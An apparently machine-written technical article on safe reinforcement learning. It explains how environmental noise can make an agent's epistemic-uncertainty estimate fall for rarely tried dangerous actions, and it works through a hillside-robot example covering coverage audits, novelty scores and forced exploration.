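# How environmental noise can make a learning agent overconfident about dangerous actions

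## Two kinds of uncertainty, and why a cautious agent must tell them apart

A learning agent is a program, sometimes controlling a robot, that improves its choices by trying actions and recording the results. To make such an agent safer, engineers often have it estimate how little it knows about an action and hold back when the estimate is high. Safety then depends on that estimate. Randomness in the agent's surroundings, such as wind, slipping wheels or a grainy camera image, can change the estimate. In some systems, randomness lowers it, so the agent treats a dangerous action as well understood after hardly trying it.

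Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. For example, a robot crossing a hillside can take a long route well back from the drop or a short ledge with no rail. Gusts of wind push it about, and falls from the ledge are rare but damaging. The robot's *state* is its situation at a given moment, such as its position and speed. An *action* is what it does next. The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to each result, and a *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines the return of a run as its accumulated rewards, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Its *value estimate* for an action is its current guess at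 the return that will follow, computed from its *training data*, the record of states, actions and results so far.

Some invented numbers show how such a guess goes wrong. Suppose that arriving by the ledge earns 10 points, arriving by the long route earns 7, and a fall loses 90. If the wind throws the robot off on one crossing in twenty, the ledge is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points on average, so the long route is better. But a robot that has crossed only ten times has about a 60% chance of never having fallen (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In that case, its records average 10 points per crossing. Each record is accurate, but there are too few of them to give a reliable average.

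In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) built a toy test environment called BridgeMaze, in which an agent must cross lava to a platform by one of three bridges. The longest has walls. A shorter one has none, so an unskilled agent may fall off it. The shortest is exposed to strong winds that appear at random and can blow even a skilled agent into the lava.

### Randomness and ignorance

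The unwalled bridge and the windy bridge are dangerous for different reasons, which correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment, while *epistemic uncertainty* comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up only the second in a dictionary. On the hillside, the robot faces aleatoric uncertainty about whether a gust will strike during its next crossing, and epistemic uncertainty about whether the ledge throws it off once in twenty crossings or once in two hundred.

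The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the agent measures. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either kind depending on the type of model and its input features. If the robot has a wind gauge, it can predict part of what looked like chance. But it must then learn how the gauge reading relates to its footing, and it has little data on that. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties together, describes how extra features lower aleatoric uncertainty on average and typically raise epistemic uncertainty.

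Algorithms can't measure an agent's ignorance directly, so they compute an *estimated epistemic uncertainty*, usually from a posterior or an ensemble. A *posterior* is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to possible models of the world after seeing the data. If many different models remain plausible, the agent knows little. An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same task, and engineers treat disagreement among them as a measure of ignorance. Either estimate can fall while the agent remains just as ignorant.

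The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when an agent can refuse, wait or find out more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter when the agent must decide at once, because it faces the same gamble either way. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier. If the object in the picture is clear but unfamiliar, the system should ask a human, who may recognise it. If something blocks the view of the object, asking is useless and the system should take another picture. A system that cannot tell these cases apart will sometimes choose the response that doesn't help.

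Vlastelica and colleagues use a planner that subtracts points for aleatoric uncertainty, which keeps the agent off the windy bridge, and adds points for epistemic uncertainty, which sends the agent to places where it lacks data. This suits an agent whose job is to explore, but an agent that has to avoid serious mistakes subtracts points for epistemic uncertainty too. In both designs, an error in the epistemic estimate directly distorts how the agent acts.

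### From an estimate to caution

The simplest cautious rule is an *uncertainty penalty*, an amount subtracted from an action's estimated value in proportion to the agent's uncertainty about it. The robot with ten lucky crossings values the ledge at 10 and the long route, which it has walked thousands of times, at 7. A penalty of 4 lowers the ledge's value to 6, so the robot takes the long route. If something then halves the estimated epistemic uncertainty, the penalty shrinks to 2, the ledge's value rises to 8, and the robot walks out onto it. Its rewards and its rule for choosing haven't changed, so inspecting its goals would not reveal the cause of the recklessness.

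Other designs use a veto. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, fitted a robot arm with a filter that checks each proposed action by predicting its consequences. The filter treats any prediction whose epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold as a known failure, and it substitutes a fallback action when it finds no safe continuation. If the filter underestimates this uncertainty, it lets the original action through.

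An agent can also ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error, but a surgical robot cannot learn by trying everything. The paper proposes that the agent ask a supervisor, called a mentor, for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent must recognise these situations accurately, or it will ask far too often. Recognising too few of them is a worse problem, because the agent does not ask and the mentor has no chance to step in. This kind of caution also requires data. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), researchers trained agents on images of digits, added random noise to the rewards, and varied the share of the images used from 1% to 100%. The agents asked for help in unfamiliar situations only once they had enough data to work out the reward function despite the noise.

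All these rules contain a point at which the agent stops treating an action as unknown. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 72 papers, defines this point explicitly. The agent has a confidence K(s, a), running from 0 towards 1, in its own model of action a in state s, and the action counts as sufficiently explored when K(s, a) is above a threshold k. An outcome is an "exploration risk" if it is undesirable and K(s, a) is below k. One of the survey's examples is an agent that falls into a hole. By this definition, the fall stops counting as an exploration risk once K(s, a) rises above k, whether it rose because the agent learned about the hole or for some other reason, even though the hole itself has not changed.

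The harm from this kind of error depends on the action. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, observes that a slightly uncertain action may be worth attempting if the agent can undo it, while the same uncertainty may be unacceptable before an irreversible action. A robot that is overconfident about a corridor loses a minute, but one that makes the same mistake on the ledge cannot try again.

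### Three ways noise can lower the estimate

Noise should ordinarily make an agent less sure. *JUCAL* says that less noise lowers aleatoric uncertainty directly and epistemic uncertainty indirectly. The indirect effect arises because the typical error of an average over n trials is σ/√n, where σ is the spread of the individual results. If the spread doubles, the agent needs four times as many trials to know the average equally well. With the same amount of data and more noise, the agent's actual epistemic uncertainty should therefore rise. If its estimate of that uncertainty falls instead, the fall must have another cause.

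One possibility is that the noise brought in useful data and the fall in the uncertainty estimate is warranted. If a gust carries the robot a few steps onto the ledge and it walks back off, it now has records of footing that it would never have collected by choice. *A Tensor Network Implementation of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a small case of noise helping an agent learn. Its author expected noise to slow learning, because each action then has several possible next states. In the plotted example, the expected return that the agent computed from its learned model came close to the optimal value after about 9 rounds of training, compared with 12 without noise. The paper's suggested explanation is that noise spread the agent's paths over more states, so it could learn more transitions. This evidence is thin, because it comes from one example graph, the explanation is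 a conjecture, and the experiment tracked returns rather than an uncertainty estimate. Still, the mechanism is plausible, so a builder should not treat every fall in the estimate as a fault.

The fall may also be unwarranted, because the agent applies confidence gained from common actions to rare ones. Learning systems have to generalise, and some also extend their estimates of familiarity to cases they have not seen. When an agent has too many possible states to count its visits to each, it can use a pseudo-count instead. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a pseudo-count can be positive for a state the agent has never visited, if that state resembles ones it has visited.

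Seo and colleagues show a more alarming version with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. Their training data included no examples of the car entering one of those regions. When they used the learned model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to somewhere safe. The model had mapped an *out-of-distribution input*, a situation or action unlike those in the training data, onto a familiar one. A detector that checked only the predicted situation would have found nothing unusual.

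Neither of these cases involves added noise. On the hillside, noise widens the range of places the robot has been. Over thousands of trips by the long route, gusts push it all over the slope, including onto the ground at both ends of the ledge, so its records contain many positions close to the dangerous ones. But it has still walked the ledge only ten times. An uncertainty estimate that depends mainly on position will fall anyway, and nobody can distinguish this fall from a warranted one by looking at the number alone.

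The last possibility lies in the measure itself. A common choice for the epistemic estimate is *mutual information*, which is how much one more outcome is expected to reveal about which model is right. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compared two learners who are trying to find the probability of a yes-or-no event. One has narrowed it down to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the other to between 0.45 and 0.85. Their ignorance is equally wide, yet the measure is lower for the learner whose range centres on fifty-fifty. (The paper prints 0.04 against 0.08; working out the integrals gives 0.039 against 0.043, a smaller gap in the same direction.)

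The gap becomes large when one range lies near certainty. Suppose the robot knows only that its chance of drifting to the outer half of the ledge is between 0 and 10% in calm weather and between 45 and 55% in gusty weather. Both ranges are ten points wide, but mutual information is about 0.015 bits in calm weather and 0.0024 bits in gusty weather, so a penalty proportional to it would shrink to a sixth. The lower value is correct, because a single outcome of a nearly even chance gives little information about the exact odds. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

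De Jong and colleagues point out that in this scheme the aleatoric and epistemic estimates add up to a total that has the same maximum as each part. An input with the maximum aleatoric estimate must therefore have an epistemic estimate of zero. In an ensemble, this happens when every model gives both outcomes a probability of 50%. Because the models agree perfectly, the epistemic estimate is zero whether they have learned that the outcomes are equally likely or have learned nothing.

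### The noisy television

The opposite error is much better known. Many agents get extra reward for visiting places where their predictions fail, on the theory that a failed prediction marks something left to learn. Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity to fit it, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is a good reason to explore. A curious agent that finds a television showing static can stay in front of it indefinitely, because the static is random and the agent never learns to predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

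*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. Despite several proposed solutions, Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still class exploration that withstands noise as an open problem. They describe the problem as confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty, and they reward the agent for improving its predictions, which it cannot do with static. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests its method on a grid of 900 cells, half showing pictures that the agent can learn to predict and half showing fresh noise.

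The same confusion makes a cautious agent timid. Seo and colleagues warn that a filter that mistakes inherent randomness for ignorance may become overly conservative. A robot with that fault would avoid every windy path, no matter how well it knew the odds. Designs that try to separate the two uncertainties can also confuse them. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) describes an agent that explores where the models in its ensemble disagree. The experimenters added a trap state where the agent was equally likely to stay put or move one step, whatever it did. The models disagreed more there because they had trained on different outcomes for the same input, and the agent explored more slowly.

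Noise can therefore raise or lower the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and changing only the formula can change the direction. De Jong and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and randomly swapped the labels on a growing share of the pictures. One common way of computing epistemic uncertainty gave higher values as the noise increased. Another, the mutual-information method, stayed roughly level and then dropped when they had scrambled every label. Wimmer and colleagues reduced the resolution of images to as little as three by three pixels, and the epistemic estimate of their ensembles stayed low and nearly flat while accuracy collapsed. Both studies used classifiers, but agents use the same formulas. Anyone who builds or evaluates a cautious agent has to find out how noise changes that agent's estimate for the actions that could do harm.

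## Check how often each action was tried, not only each state

An agent computes its estimate of ignorance from the data it has collected, so anyone checking the estimate should first look at the state coverage and action coverage of those data. *State coverage* is how much of the range of situations appears in the data. *Action coverage* is how often the agent tried each action in each kind of situation. Wind improves the hillside robot's state coverage because every gust puts the robot somewhere slightly different. But a gust doesn't make the robot choose a different action once it gets there, so action coverage can stay as low as before.

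### What noise adds to the data

Wide state coverage is worth having. A robot that has only walked down the middle of a path has no records of what its steering does near the edge, so it has to guess when a strong gust pushes it there. The small planning study in *A Tensor Network Implementation of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where noise seemed to speed up learning, illustrates the benefit. The agent started at 0 on a line and chose to go up or down one step at each of 20 moments. It lost a point whenever it dipped below 0 along the way, and 10 points if it failed to finish at 0. In the noisy version, a random push of one step was added to its move about a third of the time.

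In each round of training, the agent walked 30 paths, updated its model of what each action does at each position, and worked out a new policy from the model. Without noise, the agent can reach only even-numbered positions after an even number of moves, and the study's author noticed that the same paths kept recurring. With noise, it can reach both odd and even positions. The author suggests that this wider spread of paths is why the noisy run needed only about 9 rounds instead of 12. The two round counts are not strictly comparable, because the runs had different targets. The best policy always succeeds without noise, but with noise it met the objective on only 30% of sampled paths.

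In both versions of the experiment, the agent also reversed its chosen action one time in five, as designers often make agents do in training so that they try new actions. Without these reversals, the pushes would still have moved the noisy walker through many positions, but at each position and moment it would have taken only the action its current policy prescribed.

### A linear example

A model with two unknown numbers is enough to show how far apart the two kinds of coverage can drift. Suppose the cost of one step on the hillside is

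cost = θ₁ · position + θ₂ · ledge + noise.

Position is the robot's distance from the middle of the slope, negative on one side. Ledge is 1 if the robot steps onto the ledge and 0 otherwise. The noise has variance 1. The robot has to learn the coefficients of position and ledge, and it gives each a prior variance of 1. It then takes 10,000 steps that avoid the ledge, while gusts spread its position around 0, and two steps onto the ledge, both at position 0.

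Precision is 1 divided by the variance. Each coefficient starts with a precision of 1, and each record adds the square of the input that the coefficient multiplies. If the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared position is 0.01, so 10,000 steps add 100 to the precision of θ₁. Its variance becomes 1/101, or about 0.0099. The two tries of the ledge add 1 each to the precision of θ₂, so its variance becomes 1/3. In general, data about one coefficient can also affect the estimate of the other through a cross term, the sum of position × ledge over all the records. Here the cross term is zero because every record has a zero for at least one of the two inputs.

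If the gusts grow to a standard deviation of 1, the average squared position rises to 1, and the same 10,000 steps add 10,000 to the precision of θ₁. With no cross term, the correct variance for the robot's prediction about stepping onto the ledge at position 1 is the sum of the two coefficients' variances.

| | Gusts of 0.1 | Gusts of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of θ₁ | 101 | 10,001 |
| Variance owed to position, at position 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
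| Precision of θ₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Variance owed to the ledge | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Joint estimate for the ledge at position 1 | 0.343 | 0.333 |
| State-only estimate at position 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The correct joint estimate barely changes. An estimator that uses only the state has no term for the ledge, so it returns the same value for every action at position 1, and that value falls about a hundredfold. If the agent's uncertainty penalty is proportional to that value, the penalty for stepping onto the ledge falls by the same factor, even though the robot has tried the ledge no more often than before. To bring the ledge's own variance down to 0.01, the robot would need to try the ledge 99 times, however strong the wind.

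A joint estimate still depends on which inputs the model includes. The model above assumes that the ledge is equally bad wherever the robot steps onto it. Suppose the designers add a third term, θ₃ · position · ledge, to allow for a ledge that gets worse towards one end. Both tries took place at position 0, where the new input is zero, so the data add nothing to the precision of θ₃ and its variance stays at 1. The variance for the ledge at position 1 is then 1.333 in strong gusts, four times the earlier figure, with the same data. Without the third term, the model applies the results of two tries at one spot to the whole ledge. Noise could help fill this gap, but only if it moved the robot to other positions when it tried the ledge.

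### When the action always follows the state

The ledge is an action that the robot hardly ever takes. A less obvious gap appears when an agent acts all the time but always responds to a given state in the same way. Control engineers met this problem long before modern reinforcement learning. They commonly describe a system by the equation

x′ = Ax + Bu + w,

where x is the state now, x′ is the state a moment later, u is the action and w is random disturbance. A describes how the system moves by itself and B describes what the action does to it. Suppose the agent always sets its action by a fixed rule, u = Kx. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

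x′ = (A + BK)x + w.

A and B now appear only in the combination A + BK, so only that combination can be estimated from the data. For any matrix D of the same shape as B, replacing A with A − DK and B with B + D leaves the combination unchanged, so the new pair fits every record exactly as well as the old one.

Suppose the robot's next drift from the centre of its path is Ax + Bu plus the effect of the wind, where x is its current drift and u is its steering. If A = 0.9, B = 0.5 and the robot always follows the rule u = −0.8x, the drift halves at each step, apart from the wind, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A model with A = 0.1 and B = −0.5 gives the same result, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The two models therefore make identical predictions for every step the robot has taken, even though steering has opposite effects in them. If the robot at x = 1 tries u = 1, the first model predicts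 a drift of 1.4 and the second predicts −0.4, on the other side of the path.

The usual way to estimate A and B is to choose the pair with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the error of this estimate that requires inverting a matrix built from the recorded states and actions. In the one-dimensional case with u = Kx, that matrix is S times the matrix with rows (1, K) and (K, K²), where S is the sum of the squared states. Its determinant is S²(K² − K²) = 0, so it has no inverse. Stronger wind makes S larger, but the determinant is still zero.

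Meanwhile, the robot's estimate of the combination it can learn becomes very precise. For a system of the form x′ = ax + w, a classical result quoted by Tsiamis and colleagues gives the spread of the estimation error after T steps as roughly √((1 − a²)/T). For a = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.009. The robot would have estimated how its drift shrinks under its usual steering to within a couple of percent, but it would still not have learned whether turning the wheel left moves it left. If it had started with a variance of 1 on A and on B, its variance in the direction that separates the two models would still be exactly 1. An estimator that checks only how well the model predicts the robot's ordinary progress would miss this remaining uncertainty.

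The remedy is to vary the action deliberately by setting u = Kx + η, where η is a small random amount that doesn't depend on the state. The precision that n steps add about B is then roughly ns²/σ², where s is the standard deviation of η and σ is that of the wind. With s = 0.1, σ = 1 and 10,000 steps, the typical error in B is about 0.1. Doubling σ doubles the error, so noise in the environment makes the action's effect harder to measure and doesn't make up for missing variation in the action. Control theorists call enough variation in every direction *persistency of excitation*. Tsiamis and colleagues assume random inputs for this purpose in their basic setting. They note that full-rank noise makes the condition easier to establish because it excites all the states directly, but this noise doesn't directly vary the action.

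Noise in the robot's own motors is a partial exception. If the wheels turn slightly more or less than commanded and a sensor records their actual movement, the log contains real variation in the action. Without the sensor, the same variation looks like the effect of wind. The log should therefore store both the command and, whenever the hardware can measure it, the executed action.

An agent can sometimes do without continual variation. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee studied a learner that always uses the controller that would be best if its current estimates were true, in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026). They call an error in the estimates *invisible* if data collected under the best controller cannot reveal it, and *harmless* if it has no second-order effect on the cost of the controller the learner would choose. When every invisible error is harmless,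 a condition they credit to a September 2026 paper by Zhaobo Liu, a short warm-up with random inputs is enough. The learner's expected *regret*, its total extra cost compared with the best controller, then grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of steps. In earlier work they cite, other researchers obtained similarly slow growth without continual exploration when the engineers already knew B.

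In their one-dimensional example, an error can be harmless. If the goal is only to keep x small, with no penalty for steering, the best rule is u = −(A/B)x. Data collected under that rule can't distinguish A = 0.9, B = 0.5 from A = 1.8, B = 1, but both pairs give u = −1.8x, so confusing them doesn't change the rule. If steering is penalized, the best rule depends on more than the ratio and the condition fails. The researchers also simulated a cart balancing a pole, with 100 runs of 700,000 steps. One learner knew in advance which combination of the cart's and the pole's motion the motor could push, a combination determined by the pole's length. Its regret grew in line with the slow bound, while the regret of a learner without this knowledge grew visibly faster.

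They also proved that, in a family of systems that includes one where the condition fails, every learner's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. The hard cases are systems whose best controller uses almost no input. A learner that stays close to such a controller gets hardly any information about what the input does, so it can hardly distinguish two systems that require opposite actions. Similarly, a cautious agent learns little about an action it avoids.

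For safety, "harmless" is a limited assurance because it covers only the controller that the agent intends to use. Suppose the steering cuts out, so that u = 0. The robot's drift then shrinks by a tenth at each step if A = 0.9, but nearly doubles if A = 1.8. A designer who chose "stop steering" as the safe fallback would learn nothing about it from months of excellent data, apart from whatever the warm-up showed. A builder can therefore use the result to judge when an agent can reach good performance without much exploration, but not to justify trusting the agent's predictions about other actions.

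Better algorithms cannot make up for the missing variation either. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied systems whose state the agent observes only partly and through noise. They derived a lower bound on how much worse than the optimal controller a controller learned from a fixed set of records will perform, whatever algorithm is used. The bound depends on how much information the data-collecting policy gathered about each unknown and how sensitive the control task is to that unknown. They conclude that data collection must vary the system in the directions that matter most for the task. For the hillside robot, those directions include the ledge.

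### Learned novelty scores

Few real agents have a state as simple as a single position. Exact counts are useless when the state is a camera image or several dozen joint angles, because almost no state occurs twice, so builders often train a neural network to score novelty instead. A popular method is *random network distillation*, which Burda and colleagues introduced to help agents explore. The builder creates a target network with fixed random weights, which turns any input into a list of meaningless numbers. The builder then trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output on inputs the agent has already seen. To score a new input, the agent runs both networks and takes the squared difference between their outputs. The difference is usually small for inputs like those in the training data and larger for others.

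The method avoids the noisy-television problem in one respect. The target always gives the same output for the same input, so random outcomes can't keep the predictor's error high. Burda and colleagues checked that the score tracks familiarity by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits. Most of the images were zeros, which stood for situations the agent had seen many times, and a varying number showed one other digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. They also considered whether a good enough predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere, which would make every input look familiar, but ordinary training did not produce this result in the digit test.

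The original score takes only the agent's observation as input, which suits an explorer looking for new places. For a cautious agent, this causes the same error as the state-only estimate in the linear example. Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a predator-and-prey game on a grid. The agents visited two chosen states and took the same action, "hold", for 250 steps. They then switched to "rotate left" for 25 steps and went back to "hold" for 25 more. The original score did not react to either switch. An extended version, which also used the action, the reward and the next state, jumped when the agents first rotated and jumped again, though less, when they went back to holding.

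The extended version is still a doubtful guide to untried actions. Its jump is visible when Castagna narrows the plot to the steps around the switch, but over the whole run both curves fall towards zero. Castagna considers it a strength that the score identifies familiar states even when the action is different. That may well help with the thesis's purpose, which is to choose past experiences for one agent to share with another. But 250 rounds of holding still should give a cautious agent very little confidence about rotating. Calculating the extended score also requires the reward and the next state, which the agent doesn't have until it has acted. If the next state is random, the score also includes some of the outcome noise that the original design excluded.

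A simpler repair is to give both networks the state and the proposed action. Researchers have tested this mainly in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) wanted a score to subtract from an action's value to keep the agent close to its data. They paired recorded states from three simulated walking robots with four kinds of action: the recorded actions, uniformly random actions, actions shuffled from other states, and recorded actions plus random noise. A useful score should be low for the recorded pairs and higher for the rest.

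Rezaeifar and colleagues found that random network distillation gave nearly the same distribution of scores for the original and altered actions, and concluded that it did not discriminate well enough for this use. Their evidence is a set of histograms, with no numerical measure of the separation, although they describe the same pattern on all three robots. They then tried a network that compresses an action given the state and tries to reconstruct it, and used the reconstruction error as the score. This error was mostly higher for the altered actions, and it rose with the amount of noise added to them. An agent built on this network averaged 50.3 points over 12 walking datasets, against 52.3 for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Over 12 datasets for a simulated hand, it averaged 42.6 against 40.3.

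Two years later, *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) disputed the diagnosis. In the earlier code, the predictor had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor that is too small to copy its target makes errors on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, which makes the two harder to distinguish. When the researchers ran the method again, it did separate unseen actions from recorded ones, even with the state and action simply joined into one input. But they found that the score didn't guide the policy back to familiar actions. An agent with continuous actions finds a low-scoring action by adjusting its policy to reduce the score, and this adjustment did not work with the joined input.

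Their solution changes how the state and action enter the target network. It uses *feature-wise linear modulation*, in which one input sets a multiplier and an offset for each feature the network computes from the other, so the two interact throughout instead of simply being concatenated. With this change, the agent averaged 85.2 on simulated walking tasks and 76.6 on a set of maze tasks. On the walking tasks, CQL, which had led in the 2021 walking tests, scored 73.6. SAC-N and EDAC, which rely on ensembles, scored 84.4 and 85.2.

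The second paper casts serious doubt on the claim that random network distillation can't distinguish actions. But the high returns show only that the agent stayed near good data, not how often the score would have flagged a dangerous action. Two missing layers were enough to reverse the apparent result, and a reader of the method's description would never see such details. Builders therefore need to repeat the separation test on their own networks, using recorded states and altered actions.

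Even a score that separates tried from untried actions may not say how often the agent tried them. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, found that after long training the ordinary score no longer matched how frequently different inputs had occurred. They replaced the single target with N random ones. Each time a state–action pair appears in training, the predictor has to match one of these targets, picked at random. After n appearances, its best answer f is the average of n random picks. Let μ be the average output of all the targets and V their variance. The expected value of f² is then μ² + V/n, so the expected value of

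(f² − μ²) / V

is exactly 1/n. The agent can calculate μ and V from the frozen targets, so the predictor works as an approximate counter.

To test their method, Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the distribution of scores and the ideal one, in which the score is proportional to 1/√n. The distance was 0.0946 for the ordinary method and 0.0476 for theirs, where zero is a perfect match. Results varied between runs by about 0.04 for each method, so the improvement is real on average but not dependable in any one run. They also warn that the estimate of 1/n varies widely when n is small. This is a minor problem for exploration, and they add a second score to cover it, but it is a serious weakness when checking dangerous actions, because the actions being checked have rarely been tried.

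### How to audit coverage

To audit coverage, an auditor needs the agent's log, its policy and a list of the actions that could do harm. The auditor first groups situations finely enough to separate conditions that change the danger, such as calm and gusty weather, then counts how often the agent took each action in each group. The invented figures below show how the robot's 10,002 steps might be distributed.

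| Situation | Long route | Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the ledge, calm | 3,000 | 2 |
| Beside the ledge, gusty | 1,000 | 0 |
| Elsewhere on the slope | 6,000 | not available |

This robot has never stepped onto the ledge in gusty weather, so the lowest count among the five available pairs of situation and action is zero. Counts by situation alone don't show this gap, and they make the data look excellent because every row has at least 1,000 steps. The average over the five pairs, about 2,000 tries, doesn't show it either. The report should therefore give the lowest count and the pair it belongs to.

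When states and actions are continuous, the auditor can count neighbours. For a given state and proposed action, they find the recorded states within some distance, then count how many of those came with an action close to the proposed one. These steps should be separate because a single distance over both state and action can hide differences between actions. If a robot has 40 numbers in its state and one in its action, a distance over all 41 depends almost entirely on the state, so two opposite actions in the same place will count as neighbours. When there are too many dimensions for neighbour counts to be informative, a learned score can replace them, provided it takes the action as an input and has passed the separation test. The auditor should still look up the nearest real records for the worst cases, because a learned score is least reliable where data are scarcest.

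The auditor should check the state-action pairs that the policy might choose, which are often missing from the log. Rezaeifar and colleagues make a similar point about training. Subtracting a novelty score from the rewards in a dataset has almost no effect, because every pair in the dataset is already familiar, so they apply the score to the actions that the policy proposes. A cautious policy would pass an audit of its current choices, because the robot never proposes the ledge while the uncertainty penalty is high. The auditor should therefore set the penalty to zero, see which actions the policy would then choose, and check the coverage of those too, because the agent will take them if its estimate of ignorance falls.

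The auditor should never average over states. In the linear example, the correct joint variance averaged over all the steps in the log is about 0.00017 in both weak and strong gusts. The variance for the ledge at position 0 is 0.333, about two thousand times higher, but it adds less than 0.0001 to the average because only two of the 10,002 records are from the ledge. Adding more non-ledge steps to the log would lower the average further.

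The auditor also has to decide how many tries are enough, which depends on how much harm the action could do. In the earlier example, the robot earns 10 points for arriving by the ledge and 7 by the long route, and loses 90 for a fall, so the ledge is the better choice only if the robot falls on fewer than 3% of crossings. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 99 crossings without a fall, all in the same weather, because a robot that falls 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing that many safely (0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.049). Two safe crossings rule out very little, since even a robot that falls three times in four would complete both about 6% of the time. Few builders would run 99 crossings of a real ledge, and if they won't, the agent's confidence about the ledge has to stay low however much other data it gathers.

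If the estimated epistemic uncertainty for an action drops after the environment becomes noisier, the auditor can use the same counts to judge the drop, by comparing how often the agent had tried that action in those situations before and after. If the robot crossed the ledge 60 more times, the drop may be justified. If the count is still two, the lower estimate must come from records of other actions, and the builder needs a specific reason to believe that those records apply to the ledge.

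## Work out what forced exploration has and has not tried

Designers usually raise action coverage by *forced exploration*, which means making the agent take random actions during training. The agent then has real data on actions it would otherwise avoid, so part of the fall in its estimated epistemic uncertainty is warranted. But with the usual methods, the agent mostly tries single actions close to its normal behaviour, and a short calculation shows how much this leaves out.

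### Three common methods

In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and its preferred action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, each non-preferred action has a 2.5% chance at every step. A robot that spends 2,000 steps beside the ledge will try the ledge about 50 times, no matter how low it estimates the ledge's value to be.

Designers often shrink ε as training goes on. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that an agent with ε = 1/t at step t may never learn about events that become rarer and rarer. Suppose the robot can reach the ledge only at steps 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on. The chance that it takes a random action on even one of those steps is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + … = 1/512, or about 0.2%, even though it never stops exploring.

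When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, designers usually add random noise to it. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, half the angles tried are within 1.35 degrees of the agent's choice. The noise turns the agent at least 10 degrees further towards the ledge about once in 3.5 million steps.

An *entropy bonus*, a looser method, rewards the agent for keeping its policy random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses one to train a simulated four-legged robot. In a one-step choice where the bonus has weight α, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/α). If α = 1 and the robot values the long route at 7 and the ledge at 5, it takes the ledge 12% of the time. If one early fall lowers its estimate for the ledge to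 −10, that probability drops to about one in 24 million, so the robot practically stops learning about the ledge. High entropy also doesn't guarantee that the agent tries every action. A policy that never takes one of its four actions and chooses equally among the other three still has 79% of the maximum entropy.

### Fifty safe tries of a rare danger

Now suppose the ledge causes a fall in only 1% of tries, but a fall wrecks the robot and loses 900 points. Arriving by the ledge still earns 10 points, and the long route still earns 7. The ledge is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 900 = 0.9 points on average, so the robot should avoid it. After 50 tries, the chance that the robot has never fallen is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

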